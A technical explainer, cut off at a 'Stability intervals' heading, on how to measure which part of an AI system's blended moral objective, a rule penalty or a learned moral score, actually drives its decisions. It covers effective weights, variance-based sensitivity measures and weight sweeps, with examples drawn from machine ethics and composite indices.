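# Finding out which part of a blended moral objective drives an AI system's decisions

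## What is a blended moral objective, and what does it mean for one part to drive a decision?

A blended moral objective is a formula that scores an AI system's possible actions by combining two kinds of moral assessment. One is a penalty for breaking written rules. The other is a score from a model that has learned from human or AI judgments how acceptable different actions are. The designer gives each part a weight, and the weighted total is used to pick an action or to train a model. Such formulas belong to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to build machines that follow ethical principles. Similar formulas appear in software for self-driving cars, in agents that play text games and in the training of chatbots.

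A designer who gives written rules and learned judgment a weight of 0.5 each may not have given them equal influence over the system's decisions. Influence also depends on how large each part's scores are, how much they differ between the available options, and which situations the system meets. To measure each part's influence, we first need a clear definition of "driving a decision".

### The formula, and why designers combine two parts

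The simplest version has two terms:

U(a) = w_L·L(a) − w_R·P(a)

Here a is a possible action and U(a) is its total. L(a) is the learned moral score, which runs from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable) in the examples below. P(a) is the rule penalty, which is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. w_L and w_R are the nominal weights, which the designer writes into the formula. Real systems often have several rules, penalties that grow with the severity of the breach, or extra terms for the task itself.

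Designers combine written rules with learned norms because each covers a weakness in the other. An engineer can read a written rule and check whether an agent obeys it. But the number of relevant norms grows quickly once agents leave simple games, as Varys, Cerutti and colleagues point out in *HAVA* (2025), and many social norms are not written down. A model can learn those unwritten norms from data, but nobody can verify that it has learned all the important ones. Learned norms also often aren't ranked by severity, so a discourtesy may count as much as a danger to life.

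Delphi, a model that predicts moral judgments about everyday situations, shows both the strength and the weakness of learning. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, mostly from educated white Americans. On unseen cases it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, against 60.2 to 79.5 per cent for the general-purpose language models they compared it with. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, doing so to save a child as okay, and doing so to please a child as wrong. A rule-writer would struggle to list such distinctions in advance. Delphi also reproduced prejudices from its training data. When the researchers gave it about 8,000 statements that a particular group of people has a particular human right, its output disagreed with 1.3 per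 cent of them, with the strongest bias against groups such as poor and homeless people.

Jiang and colleagues then built a version that checks Delphi's judgments against ten written moral principles. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on deliberately difficult, morally charged cases and fell by 2.0 per cent on ordinary ones. This version looks for the most consistent set of judgments rather than adding up a weighted sum, but the motive is the same. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) classes such designs as hybrids of "top-down" rules and "bottom-up" learning, and links them to the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, in which general principles and particular judgments correct each other.

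A rule penalty lowers an action's total score, but an action that breaks the rule can still win if its learned score is high enough and the weights allow it. Varys and colleagues avoid this by using written rules as a filter. If the agent picks a forbidden action, their software executes the closest permitted one instead, so learned norms only guide the choice among permitted actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on neural networks that learn and preserve care, shows more generally that no fixed penalty can guarantee a permitted choice if the other values in the sum can grow without limit, but that a large enough penalty can if those values have a known bound.

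### Choosing with a blend and training on a blend

Some systems evaluate the formula when they make a choice. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that samples many possible paths for a car and estimates the risk each path imposes on every road user. The planner sets aside paths above a maximum acceptable risk, unless it has no alternative, and chooses the remaining path with the lowest penalty. Part of that penalty is a weighted sum of ethical principles, such as lowering the overall risk, spreading risk equally and limiting the worst possible harm. According to the paper, the weights "determine how strongly the respective principle is to be taken into account", which is the assumption an audit has to test. The principles in this planner are hand-written formulas, not learned moral scores. The planner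 computes every term for every path, so an engineer can log the terms and redo the sum afterwards.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) blends objectives when an agent chooses an action in a text-based game. The agent, originally trained only to earn game points, produces one set of probabilities over the available actions. Classifiers that detect killing, deception and other harms produce another. The program mixes the two sets with a weight α between 0 and 1, which can be changed without retraining the agent.

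Other developers use the blend as a training signal, through reinforcement learning. A model tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that rates each result. The training algorithm adjusts the model to collect as much reward as possible over time. The model's policy is its way of choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is the response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three usual steps. Developers train a language model to answer users' questions, collect human preferences to train a second model that scores responses, and then optimise the language model by sampling its responses and scoring them with the second model.

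A blended reward combines a learned score with other terms. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a study from OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) added a weighted sum of rule-based features to a learned score that rated helpfulness rather than morality. Each feature is a probability, estimated by another language model, that the response has some property, such as containing a short apology or judgmental language. They fitted the rule weights so that the total reward would rank good responses above bad ones. They argue that the combination lets rules enforce what is easy to judge, while human preference data covers qualities that are harder to quantify, such as the coherence of an essay. *AutoRule* (2025) uses a similar sum, also outside morality. It adds the share of rules that a response satisfies to a learned preference score, then subtracts a penalty for drifting too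 far from a reference version of the model.

When a blend is used in training, the developer deploys the policy without the reward. The weights w_L and w_R are not among the finished network's parameters, so an engineer cannot simply read them from the model. The model also chooses its responses without evaluating the formula, and an auditor has to infer its priorities from what it does. One project can involve both uses of a blend. Mujtaba and colleagues, for example, compare their method with an earlier agent whose training subtracted a penalty from an action's estimated value whenever a classifier judged the action harmful.

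### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot must answer a distressed user, and its designer has written a rule against lying. Action A is a comforting lie, action B is a gentle truth, and action C is a polite refusal to discuss the matter. The learned score favours the lie. The totals below use nominal weights of 0.5 each.

| Action | Learned score L | Rule penalty P | 0.5·L | 0.5·P | Total U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
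| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.450 | 0.500 | −0.050 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.55 | 0 | 0.275 | 0 | 0.275 |

The system chooses B. When people ask which part of the objective drove that choice, they commonly mean one of three things, and the answer depends on which one they mean.

**Size.** A term might count as the driver if it is the largest in the sum. For B, the chosen action, the learned score supplies the entire total of 0.300 and the penalty is zero, so an engineer who looked only at B would conclude that the rule played no part. For A, the weighted penalty of 0.500 is larger than the weighted learned score of 0.450, which is why A lost.

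A term might count as the driver if it accounts for most of the **variation** in total score over many cases. Its measured share of that variation is its effective weight. Across the three actions above, the weighted penalty varies by 0.500 and the weighted learned score by only 0.175, so the penalty changes the totals more. But three actions in one situation are far too few to estimate an effective weight. In a system that rarely encounters options that break a rule, the penalty would nearly always be zero, and its share could be small even with the same weights.

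A term is **decisive** if removing it would change the action chosen. Without the penalty, A wins with 0.450. Without the learned score, A has −0.500 while B and C tie at zero, and the programmer's tie-breaking method determines which of the two is chosen. So the penalty eliminated A, and the learned score put B ahead of C by 0.025. Neither term alone is enough to select B, so there is no good answer to which one drove the choice.

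Statisticians face a similar problem in regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviews Christopher Achen's distinction between three kinds of importance. Theoretical importance is the coefficient itself, which corresponds to the nominal weight. Level importance is the coefficient multiplied by the variable's average, which is close to size. Dispersion importance concerns the spread of the outcome. Decisiveness has no counterpart in Achen's list, because a regression predicts a number and does not choose between actions. Grömping finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the many measures in use and advises choosing one to suit the research question. An auditor of a moral objective also has to choose a measure to suit the question being asked.

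### A large term can decide nothing

Size is the least reliable of the three. Suppose the chatbot's situation changes so that all three actions break the rule. The totals for B and C fall by 0.5, while A's stays the same because it already included the penalty. The totals are now −0.050 for A, −0.200 for B and −0.225 for C. The weighted penalty is now the largest number in every row, yet A would win by the same margin if the designer deleted the rule.

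The algebra is short. The system prefers action a to action b when U(a) − U(b) is positive, and

U(a) − U(b) = w_L·[L(a) − L(b)] − w_R·[P(a) − P(b)].

Only differences between the options enter. A term that is equal for both options cancels, whatever its weight.

Similarly, many reinforcement learning algorithms set the direction and size of each training update using the advantage, which is how much better an output scored than its alternatives. A bonus that every response to a prompt receives equally therefore does not train the model to prefer one response to another. Mu and colleagues had to allow for such shared amounts when they compared reward functions, because the learned score has a different base level on different prompts. They subtracted the reward of the ideal response from the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt and examined the differences.

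A term that adds the same amount to every option in a situation can also distort a measure of variation. If that amount differs greatly between situations, the term can account for much of the variation in total score without affecting any of the choices. An auditor who wants to explain choices should therefore compare options within each situation before pooling the results.

The cancellation holds for a single choice between fixed options but can fail over a sequence of actions. In a small grid world that Varys and colleagues use as an illustration, the agent loses one point for each ordinary move and gains 100 on reaching its goal. The penalty per move is the same in every direction, but a longer route incurs it more often, so it favours short routes.

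### What a 50/50 weighting would have to mean

Although the chatbot's designer wrote equal weights, the rule works almost like a prohibition. Since L cannot exceed 1, an action that breaks the rule can total at most 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Since L cannot fall below 0, an action that keeps the rule totals at least 0. A permitted action therefore always beats a forbidden one, except for a tie when the forbidden action has a learned score of 1 and the permitted one has a score of 0. If most situations offer both kinds of action, this is hidden dominance, where one term settles most outcomes although the nominal weights suggest a balance. If forbidden actions rarely come up, the learned score settles most outcomes under the same formula.

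Published systems show similar gaps between weights and influence. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) train a simulated car's collision decisions on a sum of three rewards. They give a base safety reward a weight of 0.3 and a learned human-preference score a weight of 0.7, which they say makes human preferences "the dominant signal". They also define an optional 100-point penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, which is off by default. The software limits the learned score to between −3 and 3, so after weighting it can change the difference between two actions' totals by at most 4.2 points, far too little to offset the penalty when it is switched on. Mbrice and colleagues intended this and say so, but a reader would not guess it from the weights alone.

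In tests by Mujtaba and colleagues, an even mixture of game reward and ethics moved an agent's behaviour most of the way to where full ethical control took it. Across ten games, the agent averaged 29.67 points with no ethical steering, 15.6 with α at 0.5 and 11.9 with the ethics classifiers in full control. Ethical violations, on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 100, fell from 162.05 to 100.1 and then to 94.7. The halfway setting therefore produced about 79 per cent of the full loss of points and 92 per cent of the full reduction in violations. However, the scores at the ethical end varied considerably between versions of the agent, and the blend is similar to the rule-and-score formula but not the same, because it mixes game reward with learned ethics classifiers.

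A designer who claims a 50/50 weighting could mean that the two terms have similar typical sizes, that they account for equal shares of the variation in scores, or that each is decisive equally often. The designer could also mean that the penalty for breaking the rule equals the full range of the learned score, which is all that the weights in the chatbot example establish. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and most of them depend on the case distribution, meaning the set of situations over which the auditor measures and how often each occurs. Together they concern the system's effective priorities, the trade-offs it makes in practice whatever its formula. For any stated weighting, the auditor therefore has to ask in which of these senses, and over which situations, it would be true of what the system does.

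## Why do the stated weights not show how much each part matters?

A term's effective weight is its share of the variation in the total score. It depends on both the term's nominal weight and how much the term varies. A learned moral score that hardly changes from one option to the next can do little to separate them, even with a large nominal weight. An engineer can calculate effective weights from logged scores.

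### Deriving the effective weight

Write the total score as Y = w_1·X_1 + … + w_k·X_k, where each X_i is one term and a penalty has a minus sign in front of its weight. Variance measures how much a quantity varies. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. Because covariances add up across a sum,

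Var(Y) = Cov(Y, Y) = Cov(w_1·X_1, Y) + … + Cov(w_k·X_k, Y).

Dividing each piece by Var(Y) gives the effective weight of term i:

e_i = Cov(w_i·X_i, Y) / Var(Y).

The pieces add up to Var(Y), so the effective weights add up to one. The same formula applies to rewards in training, where the relevant variation is between outputs that are compared with each other in the same update.

Expanding the top of the fraction shows what moves a share:

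Cov(w_i·X_i, Y) = w_i²·Var(X_i) + the sum of w_i·w_j·Cov(X_i, X_j) over all the other terms j.

The first part depends on the term's spread and the square of its weight, so doubling the weight quadruples this part. The rest depends on whether the term moves with the other terms or against them. For a yes-or-no rule, the spread depends on how often options break the rule. If a fraction p of them do, the penalty's variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when half the options break the rule and zero when none or all of them do.

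### Equal weights, very unequal shares

Suppose a designer gives a learned score and a rule penalty equal weights. In the cases the auditor has logged, the learned score varies little because the model rates most options between about 0.5 and 0.7. Its standard deviation is 0.05, so its variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. One option in five breaks the rule, so the penalty's variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to 0.1625. The learned score's effective weight is therefore 0.0025 / 0.1625, or about 1.5 per cent, and the penalty's is about 98.5 per cent.

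If the cases include only options that break no rule, the penalty is always zero and has no variance. The learned score then has an effective weight of 100 per cent, even though the formula and its weights have not changed. An auditor who tests the system on prompts designed to provoke rule-breaking could correctly calculate that the rule determines nearly every decision, while a colleague who samples ordinary traffic could correctly calculate the opposite.

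Between these extremes the share changes quickly. If one option in a hundred breaks the rule, the learned score's effective weight is about 20 per cent. The two shares are equal when about one option in 400 breaks it. Estimates become unreliable when breaches are this rare. In a sample of 1,000 options, an auditor would expect two or three breaches but could easily find one or five. The learned score's estimated share would be 71 per cent with one breach and 33 per cent with five.

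Pooling all the options, instead of comparing them within each situation, can also change the shares a great deal. Suppose some topics get low learned scores whatever the system does, so the average score varies between situations with a standard deviation of 0.2. Within each situation, the learned score's standard deviation is still 0.05, and one option in five still breaks the rule. The learned score's share is then about 21 per cent across all options, but it returns to 1.5 per cent after subtracting each situation's average from its options.

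### Exam marks, country indices and university rankings

Exam designers ran into this problem decades ago. If a course grade averages an essay and a mathematics paper, and nearly everyone gets between 60 and 65 on the essay while the mathematics marks run from 20 to 95, the mathematics paper largely determines the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) traces the term "effective weight", and the covariance formula above, to work on test scoring by Julian Stanley and Marilyn Wang in 1968 and 1970. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) cites an earlier procedure, from 1938, for finding weights that equalise the components' contributions.

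Much of the recent evidence comes from composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score for a country or an institution. Their designers often choose the weights by asking experts to divide 100 tokens among the variables according to importance. Paruolo and colleagues tested whether the weights matched the variables' influence on the score in six such indices: the 2009 and 2010 versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index, two university rankings from 2008, an index of African governance and an index of sustainability.

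They measured influence with the correlation ratio:

S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X_i] is the average index value among cases that share a given value of X_i. Paruolo and colleagues estimated it by plotting the index against one variable and fitting a smooth curve. They then divided the variance of the curve by the variance of the index. The result, S_i, is the fraction by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if that variable were fixed. If the curve is a straight line, S_i is the squared correlation between the variable and the index. Paruolo and colleagues prefer S_i to the effective weight because it is never negative and detects curved relationships.

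In the 2009 Human Development Index, life expectancy and income per person each had a weight of one third, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. Over the 142 countries with complete data, the correlation ratios, which measure each indicator's influence on the index, were 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.84 for income, 0.78 for literacy and 0.81 for enrolment. Enrolment had a third of income's weight but almost the same influence. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic". Countries that do well on one indicator tend to do well on the others, with correlations from 0.70 to 0.81, so each indicator ranks the countries in roughly the same order.

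In the university ranking published by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, some parts mattered more than their stated weights suggested and others mattered less. In a short companion paper, *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo rescaled the correlation ratios to add up to 100 per cent so that readers could compare them with the weights.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Share of measured influence |
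|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 36% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 17% |
| Staff-to-student ratio | 20% | 9% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 24% |
| International staff | 5% | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 7% |

The staff-to-student ratio, the ranking's measure of teaching, had less than half of its stated importance, while recruiters' opinions had more than double their stated importance. In the rival ranking from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where every weight was either 10 or 20 per cent, the measured shares all fell between 15 and 19 per cent.

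To compare whole indices, Paruolo and colleagues divided each variable's weight by the largest weight, did the same with the correlation ratios, and recorded the largest gap between the two for any variable. The gap was 0.63 for the 2009 Human Development Index, 0.42 for the *Times* ranking and 0.36 for the Shanghai ranking. The sustainability index had the largest gap, 0.91. Two of its components, sustainable use of resources and a sustainable world, had equal weights of two sevenths but correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06, because some components rose where others fell. The 2010 Human Development Index, which gave equal weights to three components with similar spreads and correlations, had a gap of only 0.07. So whether nominal weights match measured influence depends on the data.

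### When the rule and the learned score overlap

Rescaling every term to the same standard deviation would remove the distortion from unequal spreads but not the distortion from correlation. Paruolo and colleagues show this with the example of a university dean who averages standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, teaching has more influence on the average than publications, despite their equal weights. The correlation ratio is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications, a factor of nearly three, while the effective weights are 39 and 23 per cent, a factor of 1.7.

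A moral objective is likely to have the same problem. A model that learned from human judgments will usually give an option a lower score if it breaks a rule against lying. Sometimes the score will rise instead, as with the comforting lie in the chatbot example. The table takes the earlier case, with equal weights and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.4, and adds a correlation between the learned score and rule-breaking. It assumes a straight-line relationship between the two. Each cell gives the figure for the learned score, followed by the figure for the penalty.

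| Correlation between learned score and rule-breaking | Effective weights | Correlation ratios | Shapley effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (rule-breaking options score lower) | 6.8% / 93.2% | 34% / 99% | 18% / 82% |
| 0 | 1.5% / 98.5% | 1.5% / 98.5% | 1.5% / 98.5% |
| +0.5 (rule-breaking options score higher) | −5.3% / 105.3% | 16% / 99% | 9% / 91% |

With no correlation, the measures agree. With a correlation of −0.5, the learned score's influence is 7, 18 or 34 per cent, depending on the measure. With a correlation of +0.5, its effective weight is negative. A higher learned score still raises an option's total, but options with higher learned scores break the rule more often, so they tend to have lower totals. Paruolo and colleagues object that a negative number cannot be a portion of the variance. The minus sign is still useful to an auditor because it signals that the two parts of the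 objective conflict.

The correlation ratios in the top row add up to 133 per cent because the learned score and the rule move together, and both ratios count the variation they share. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, separate this shared variation from the rest. They predict one variable from all the others, subtract the prediction, and measure how much of the index's variation the remainder accounts for. In the top row, this splits the learned score's 34 per cent into about 1 per cent of its own and 33 per cent from its correlation with the rule. They note that changing a variable's weight may have very little effect on the results when nearly all of its influence comes from correlation.

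Engineers who study complicated computer models use a broader family of measures, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They split a model's output into the effects of each input alone, the effects of each pair of inputs, and so on. An input's first-order Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that comes from that input alone, which equals the correlation ratio. The total index adds the input's interactions with every other group of inputs, as *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains.

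A weighted sum of independent terms has no interactions, so the first-order and total indices are equal, and both match the effective weight. The two indices differ if, for example, the designer has a broken rule set the total to zero, so that U = L·(1 − P). If the learned score averages 0.6, with the same spreads as before and no correlation, its first-order index is 2.7 per cent and its total index is 3.4 per cent. The difference is due to an interaction, because the learned score counts only when the option keeps the rule.

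This accounting works only when the inputs are independent. When they are correlated, there is no longer a single way to split the output into separate effects, and *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) notes that Sobol indices can become negative. In the top row of the table, the first-order indices are 34 and 99 per cent, so the index for the pair has to be −33 per cent to bring the total to 100. The objective is a plain sum with no interaction, so the negative figure comes entirely from the correlation. The learned score's total index is just as strange, at 1 per cent, far below its first-order index of 34 per cent.

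Shapley effects, which adapt a method from game theory for sharing out winnings, are never negative and always add up to the whole variance, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) points out. For two inputs, an input's Shapley effect is the average of the variance it explains alone and the variance left over once the other input is known. For the learned score these are 34 and 1 per cent, which average to 18. But Shapley effects can assign a share of the variance to a term that does nothing. If the designer sets the learned score's weight to zero and the correlation stays at −0.5, its effective weight is zero, but its Shapley effect is 12.5 per cent and its correlation ratio is 25 per cent, because the score still predicts whether an option breaks the rule.

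Mathematicians are still working on alternatives. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique split exists for dependent inputs under two mild conditions, one of which rules out inputs that are perfect functions of each other. It applies the method to pairs of yes-or-no inputs, the form that written rules often take. The split is unique for one particular definition of each input's part, but other definitions are possible. *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish* (Carlson, 2014), a report on test scores, proves that a component's own contribution to a total is unambiguously defined only if the components are uncorrelated. An auditor who finds a substantial correlation between the rule and the learned score should therefore report it alongside any percentage assigned to either one.

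### Can a designer choose weights that give the intended influence?

With two terms, the designer can always get an equal split by giving the weighted terms the same standard deviation. In the example, this means weighting the learned score eight times as heavily as the penalty (8 × 0.05 = 0.4). Every measure in the table is then the same for both terms, whatever their correlation, unless they cancel each other completely.

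Unequal targets and longer formulas are harder, so Becker and colleagues use a computer search, with the designers' original weights as the target shares. The search starts from a set of weights, estimates each variable's correlation ratio, rescales the ratios to add up to one, and adds up their squared differences from the target shares. It then adjusts the weights and repeats until it can't reduce that sum any further.

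The search worked well on an index of how much water European landscapes retain, which covers 4,789 river catchments. The five variables had equal weights of 0.20, but their shares of influence ranged from 9.6 per cent for groundwater to 31.3 per cent for slope. The search raised groundwater's weight to 0.29, lowered slope's to 0.10 and changed the others by less, which gave every variable a 20 per cent share. The variables were only weakly correlated, so the search mainly had to correct for differences in spread.

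The search for weights that would give each component its intended share failed on the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage their oil, gas and mining. The designers gave reporting practices a weight of 0.4 and three other components 0.2 each. The measured share for reporting practices was 30 per cent, and the correlations between components ranged from 0.41 to 0.82. The only weights found that produced the intended shares included −0.46 for safeguards and quality controls, so a country would have lost points for having better safeguards. When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, the search put almost all the weight on reporting practices. Even then, the share for reporting practices was only 37 per cent, because the other components were correlated with it and so still had shares of their own.

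Paruolo and colleagues had met the same obstacle. For straight-line relationships, they derived a formula that gives the only set of weights, adding up to one, that reaches a given target. When they applied it to five of their indices, four required negative weights. Beauducel and Kock give essentially the same solution for standardised variables. In simulated data where two of five variables were meant to have four times the influence of the others, their method kept that ratio at every level of correlation, while an ordinary weighted sum lost it as the correlations became more uneven. They propose the method for investment funds, where a negative weight may make sense. In a moral objective, however, a negative weight on the learned score would reward actions that the model rates as less acceptable.

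When a rule and a learned score are correlated, there is a limit to how far the weights can change each one's share of the correlation ratios. Let a and b be the standard deviations of the two weighted terms, and let r be the correlation between their contributions to the total, Y. If the relationships are linear, the correlation ratios are (a + rb)²/Var(Y) and (b + ra)²/Var(Y). If r is positive, the first divided by the second approaches r² as a shrinks towards zero, and 1/r² as b does. In the top row of the table, r is 0.5 because the learned score is low when the penalty applies, so no positive weights can push the learned score's share of the sum of the two correlation ratios below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent. With r at 0.9, the possible range is only about 45 to 55 per cent.

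The effective weight has no such limit here, since positive weights can produce any value between 0 and 100 per cent. So a target that is impossible on one measure may be easy to reach on another, and a designer who says that the rule should have 90 per cent of the influence needs to say how to measure influence.

### Equal say between moral views

Philosophers debate a closely related problem called moral uncertainty, which is how to act when you are unsure which moral theory is right. One proposal is to add up the theories' ratings of each action, weighting each theory by how much you believe it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the answer depends on the units. If one theory's ratings are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets a million times more influence than it should.

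Putting both theories on a scale from 0 to 1 can fail badly. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example. Sophie has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1 per cent confidence in an absolute ban on certain acts, including lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories run from 0 to 1, the lie is as wrong on the absolute view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban is only 0.000001 per cent. This happens because the ban puts every act at one end of its scale or the other, while utilitarianism puts almost all everyday choices close together in the middle. The same mismatch arises when an objective combines a yes-or-no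 penalty with a learned score that clusters around 0.6.

The paper's preferred remedy is to give every theory's ratings the same variance. Ecoffet and Lehman built this into agents facing versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. For each theory, they calculated the variance of its ratings across the actions available at each moment, averaged this over the moments the agent meets, and divided the ratings by the resulting standard deviation. This is circular, because the scaling affects what the agent does, which affects the moments it meets and therefore the scaling. The scaling settled down in their experiments, but they also constructed a case in which it never would.

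Equalising variance also makes choices depend on options that nobody would take. Ecoffet and Lehman gave their agent the extra option of causing a "doomsday", which the utilitarian theory rated at −300 and the rule-based theory at −10. Neither theory ever favoured it, but it increased the spread of the utilitarian ratings far more than that of the rule-based ones. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrank the utilitarian case for diverting the trolley, and in many situations the agent switched to doing nothing. The effective weight is sensitive in the same way, so an auditor who logs every action a system could take, including ones it would never choose, may get shares that are a poor guide to close decisions.

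### Weights as exchange rates

A designer could reply that the weights are correct, because a weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate between units. Saltelli and colleagues report that most practitioners see weights this way. If one variable has twice the weight of another, gaining a full point on the second makes up for losing half a point on the first. With equal weights in the moral objective, breaking the rule lowers the total by as much as losing one full point of learned score. That holds for every set of cases, whereas the effective weight went from 1.5 to 100 per cent when the cases changed. A designer who wanted only a full point of acceptability to justify a breach has the weights they intended, and the 98.5 per cent describes only the options that the system happened to meet.

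The reply is correct, and it also counts against adjusting weights just to equalise the shares. In the uncorrelated example, weighting the learned score eight times as heavily as the penalty reduces the effective penalty for a breach from 1 point of learned score to 0.125. An action that breaks the rule would then win whenever the model rated it more than 0.125 higher than one that keeps it. A designer who cares about the rule may find that unacceptable. Equal shares also would not make the two parts win equally often. If the learned scores follow a bell curve, a given option that breaks the rule would beat a given option that keeps it only about 4 per cent of the time. Variance shares and tests that remove a term can disagree for related reasons.

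But the designer can't tell from the exchange rate whether the trade is possible in practice. Saltelli and colleagues observe that a country can hardly offset a loss by gaining a full point on a variable that barely differs between countries. In the moral example, a full point is 20 standard deviations of the learned score, so the system would almost never find an option good enough to justify a breach.

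A weight's effect also depends on the units of the score it multiplies. A designer can say what it means to break a rule once, but a difference of 0.1 in a neural network's output has no fixed moral meaning. If engineers retrain the model and the new scores keep the same order but are twice as spread out, a formula with unchanged weights will accept breaches it used to reject. When designers set weights by asking people how important each part is, as with the 100 tokens, people rate importance without saying how much of one part they would give up for a unit of another.

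Saltelli and colleagues describe a method, from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, in which weights do measure importance. It compares options in pairs. The option that is better on a criterion gets that criterion's whole weight, however small its lead, and a tie splits the weight. For the chatbot with weights of 0.5 each, the gentle truth beats the polite refusal by 0.75 to 0.25, because they tie on the rule and the truth has the higher learned score. The gentle truth and the comforting lie tie at 0.5 each, because the truth does better on the rule and the lie has the higher learned score. The two parts are now equally important, but the system can't choose between telling the truth and lying. The method also ignores the size of every difference, so the result would be the same if the model rated the lie only 0.01 higher than the truth.

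## What does changing the weights reveal?

Variance shares describe a system only at the weights its designer chose. In a weight sweep, the auditor varies one weight over a range and records how the system's behaviour changes. If behaviour stays the same over most of the range, the designer's exact number hardly matters. If it changes abruptly close to that number, a small error in the weight could change what the system does.

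### How to run a sweep

The auditor fixes a set of cases, each with its list of available actions. With two terms, only the ratio between the weights affects the choice of action, so the auditor can set w_L = 1 − w_R. The auditor then moves w_R from 0 to 1 and finds the chosen action in every case at each value. Three curves summarise the results: how often the chosen action breaks the rule, the average learned score of the chosen actions, and how often the choice differs from the one at the nominal weights.

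The amount of work depends on how the system uses the blend. If it evaluates the formula at the moment of choice and logs both scores for every option, the auditor can redo the sums in a spreadsheet. If each choice leads to a new situation, as in a game, the auditor must rerun the agent at every weight but need not retrain it. If the developer used the blend as a training reward, the auditor must train new models, preferably several at each weight with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples.

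For a single logged case, a short calculation replaces the sweep. The chatbot from the first section can tell a comforting lie (learned score 0.90, breaks the rule) or a gentle truth (0.60, keeps it). The two totals are equal when

(1 − w_R)·0.90 − w_R = (1 − w_R)·0.60, so w_R = 0.30/1.30, or about 0.23.

This is the switching weight. The chatbot lies at any weight below it and tells the truth from there up to just below 1. The designer chose 0.5, but 0.25 or 0.95 would have given the same answer. At exactly 1, telling the truth ties with the polite refusal.

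More generally, if the best forbidden action's learned score is d higher than the best permitted action's, the switching weight is d/(1 + d). Since d cannot exceed 1, the switching weight cannot exceed 0.5. For a yes-or-no rule, the decision therefore does not change between weights of 0.5 and 1, and concentrating a sweep on that half of the range wastes effort.

Over many cases, the height of the rule-breaking curve at a given weight is the share of cases with a higher switching weight. Suppose every case offers one forbidden and one permitted action, and their learned scores are drawn independently from the same bell curve, with the standard deviation of 0.05 used earlier.

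| Rule weight w_R | Choices that break the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 6% |
| 0.20 | 0.02% |
| 0.50 | practically none |

The system is extremely sensitive to the weight when it is set to 0, 0.05 and 0.10, but changing it between 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has no effect. An auditor who tried only one of these sets of values would reach a conclusion that is right for that range but not for the other.

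### Flat stretches, jumps and reversals

A flat stretch around the nominal weight can mean either that one term dominates or that the cases never bring the two terms into conflict. The auditor can tell these apart by extending the sweep to w_R = 0. If the system never breaks the rule at 0, the cases do not test the rule. If it breaks the rule often at 0 and almost never at 0.1, the rule dominates at all weights above 0.1.

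A total can stay nearly flat while its parts change. In the text-based games that Mujtaba and colleagues used, total violations barely fell between an even mixture and full control by the ethics classifiers, but the score for killing fell from 101 to 50. An auditor with several rules should therefore plot violations of each one separately.

A jump means that many cases have nearly the same switching weight, that no available action lies between two extremes, or that intermediate actions exist but the weighted sum never selects them. A nominal weight close to a jump is a practical concern because retraining the learned model or rescaling its scores could move the system to the other side of the jump.

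A reversal occurs when a higher rule weight leads to more rule-breaking. This cannot happen if the system evaluates the exact sum over the same options. Suppose raising the rule weight makes it switch from action a to action b. A higher rule weight helps b relative to a only if b has the smaller penalty. So a reversal points to something outside the formula, such as a programming error, a change in the situations the agent meets, or a failure in training.

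In agents whose training had already included a penalty for harmful actions, Mujtaba and colleagues found that trespassing and stealing violations were lowest at α = 0.6 and rose when the classifiers had more control. This could be because an early choice changes which scenes the agent meets later, because the classifiers were right only about 89 per cent of the time, or because the averages came from ten playthroughs per agent. The results do not show which of these explains the rise.

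### Stability intervals

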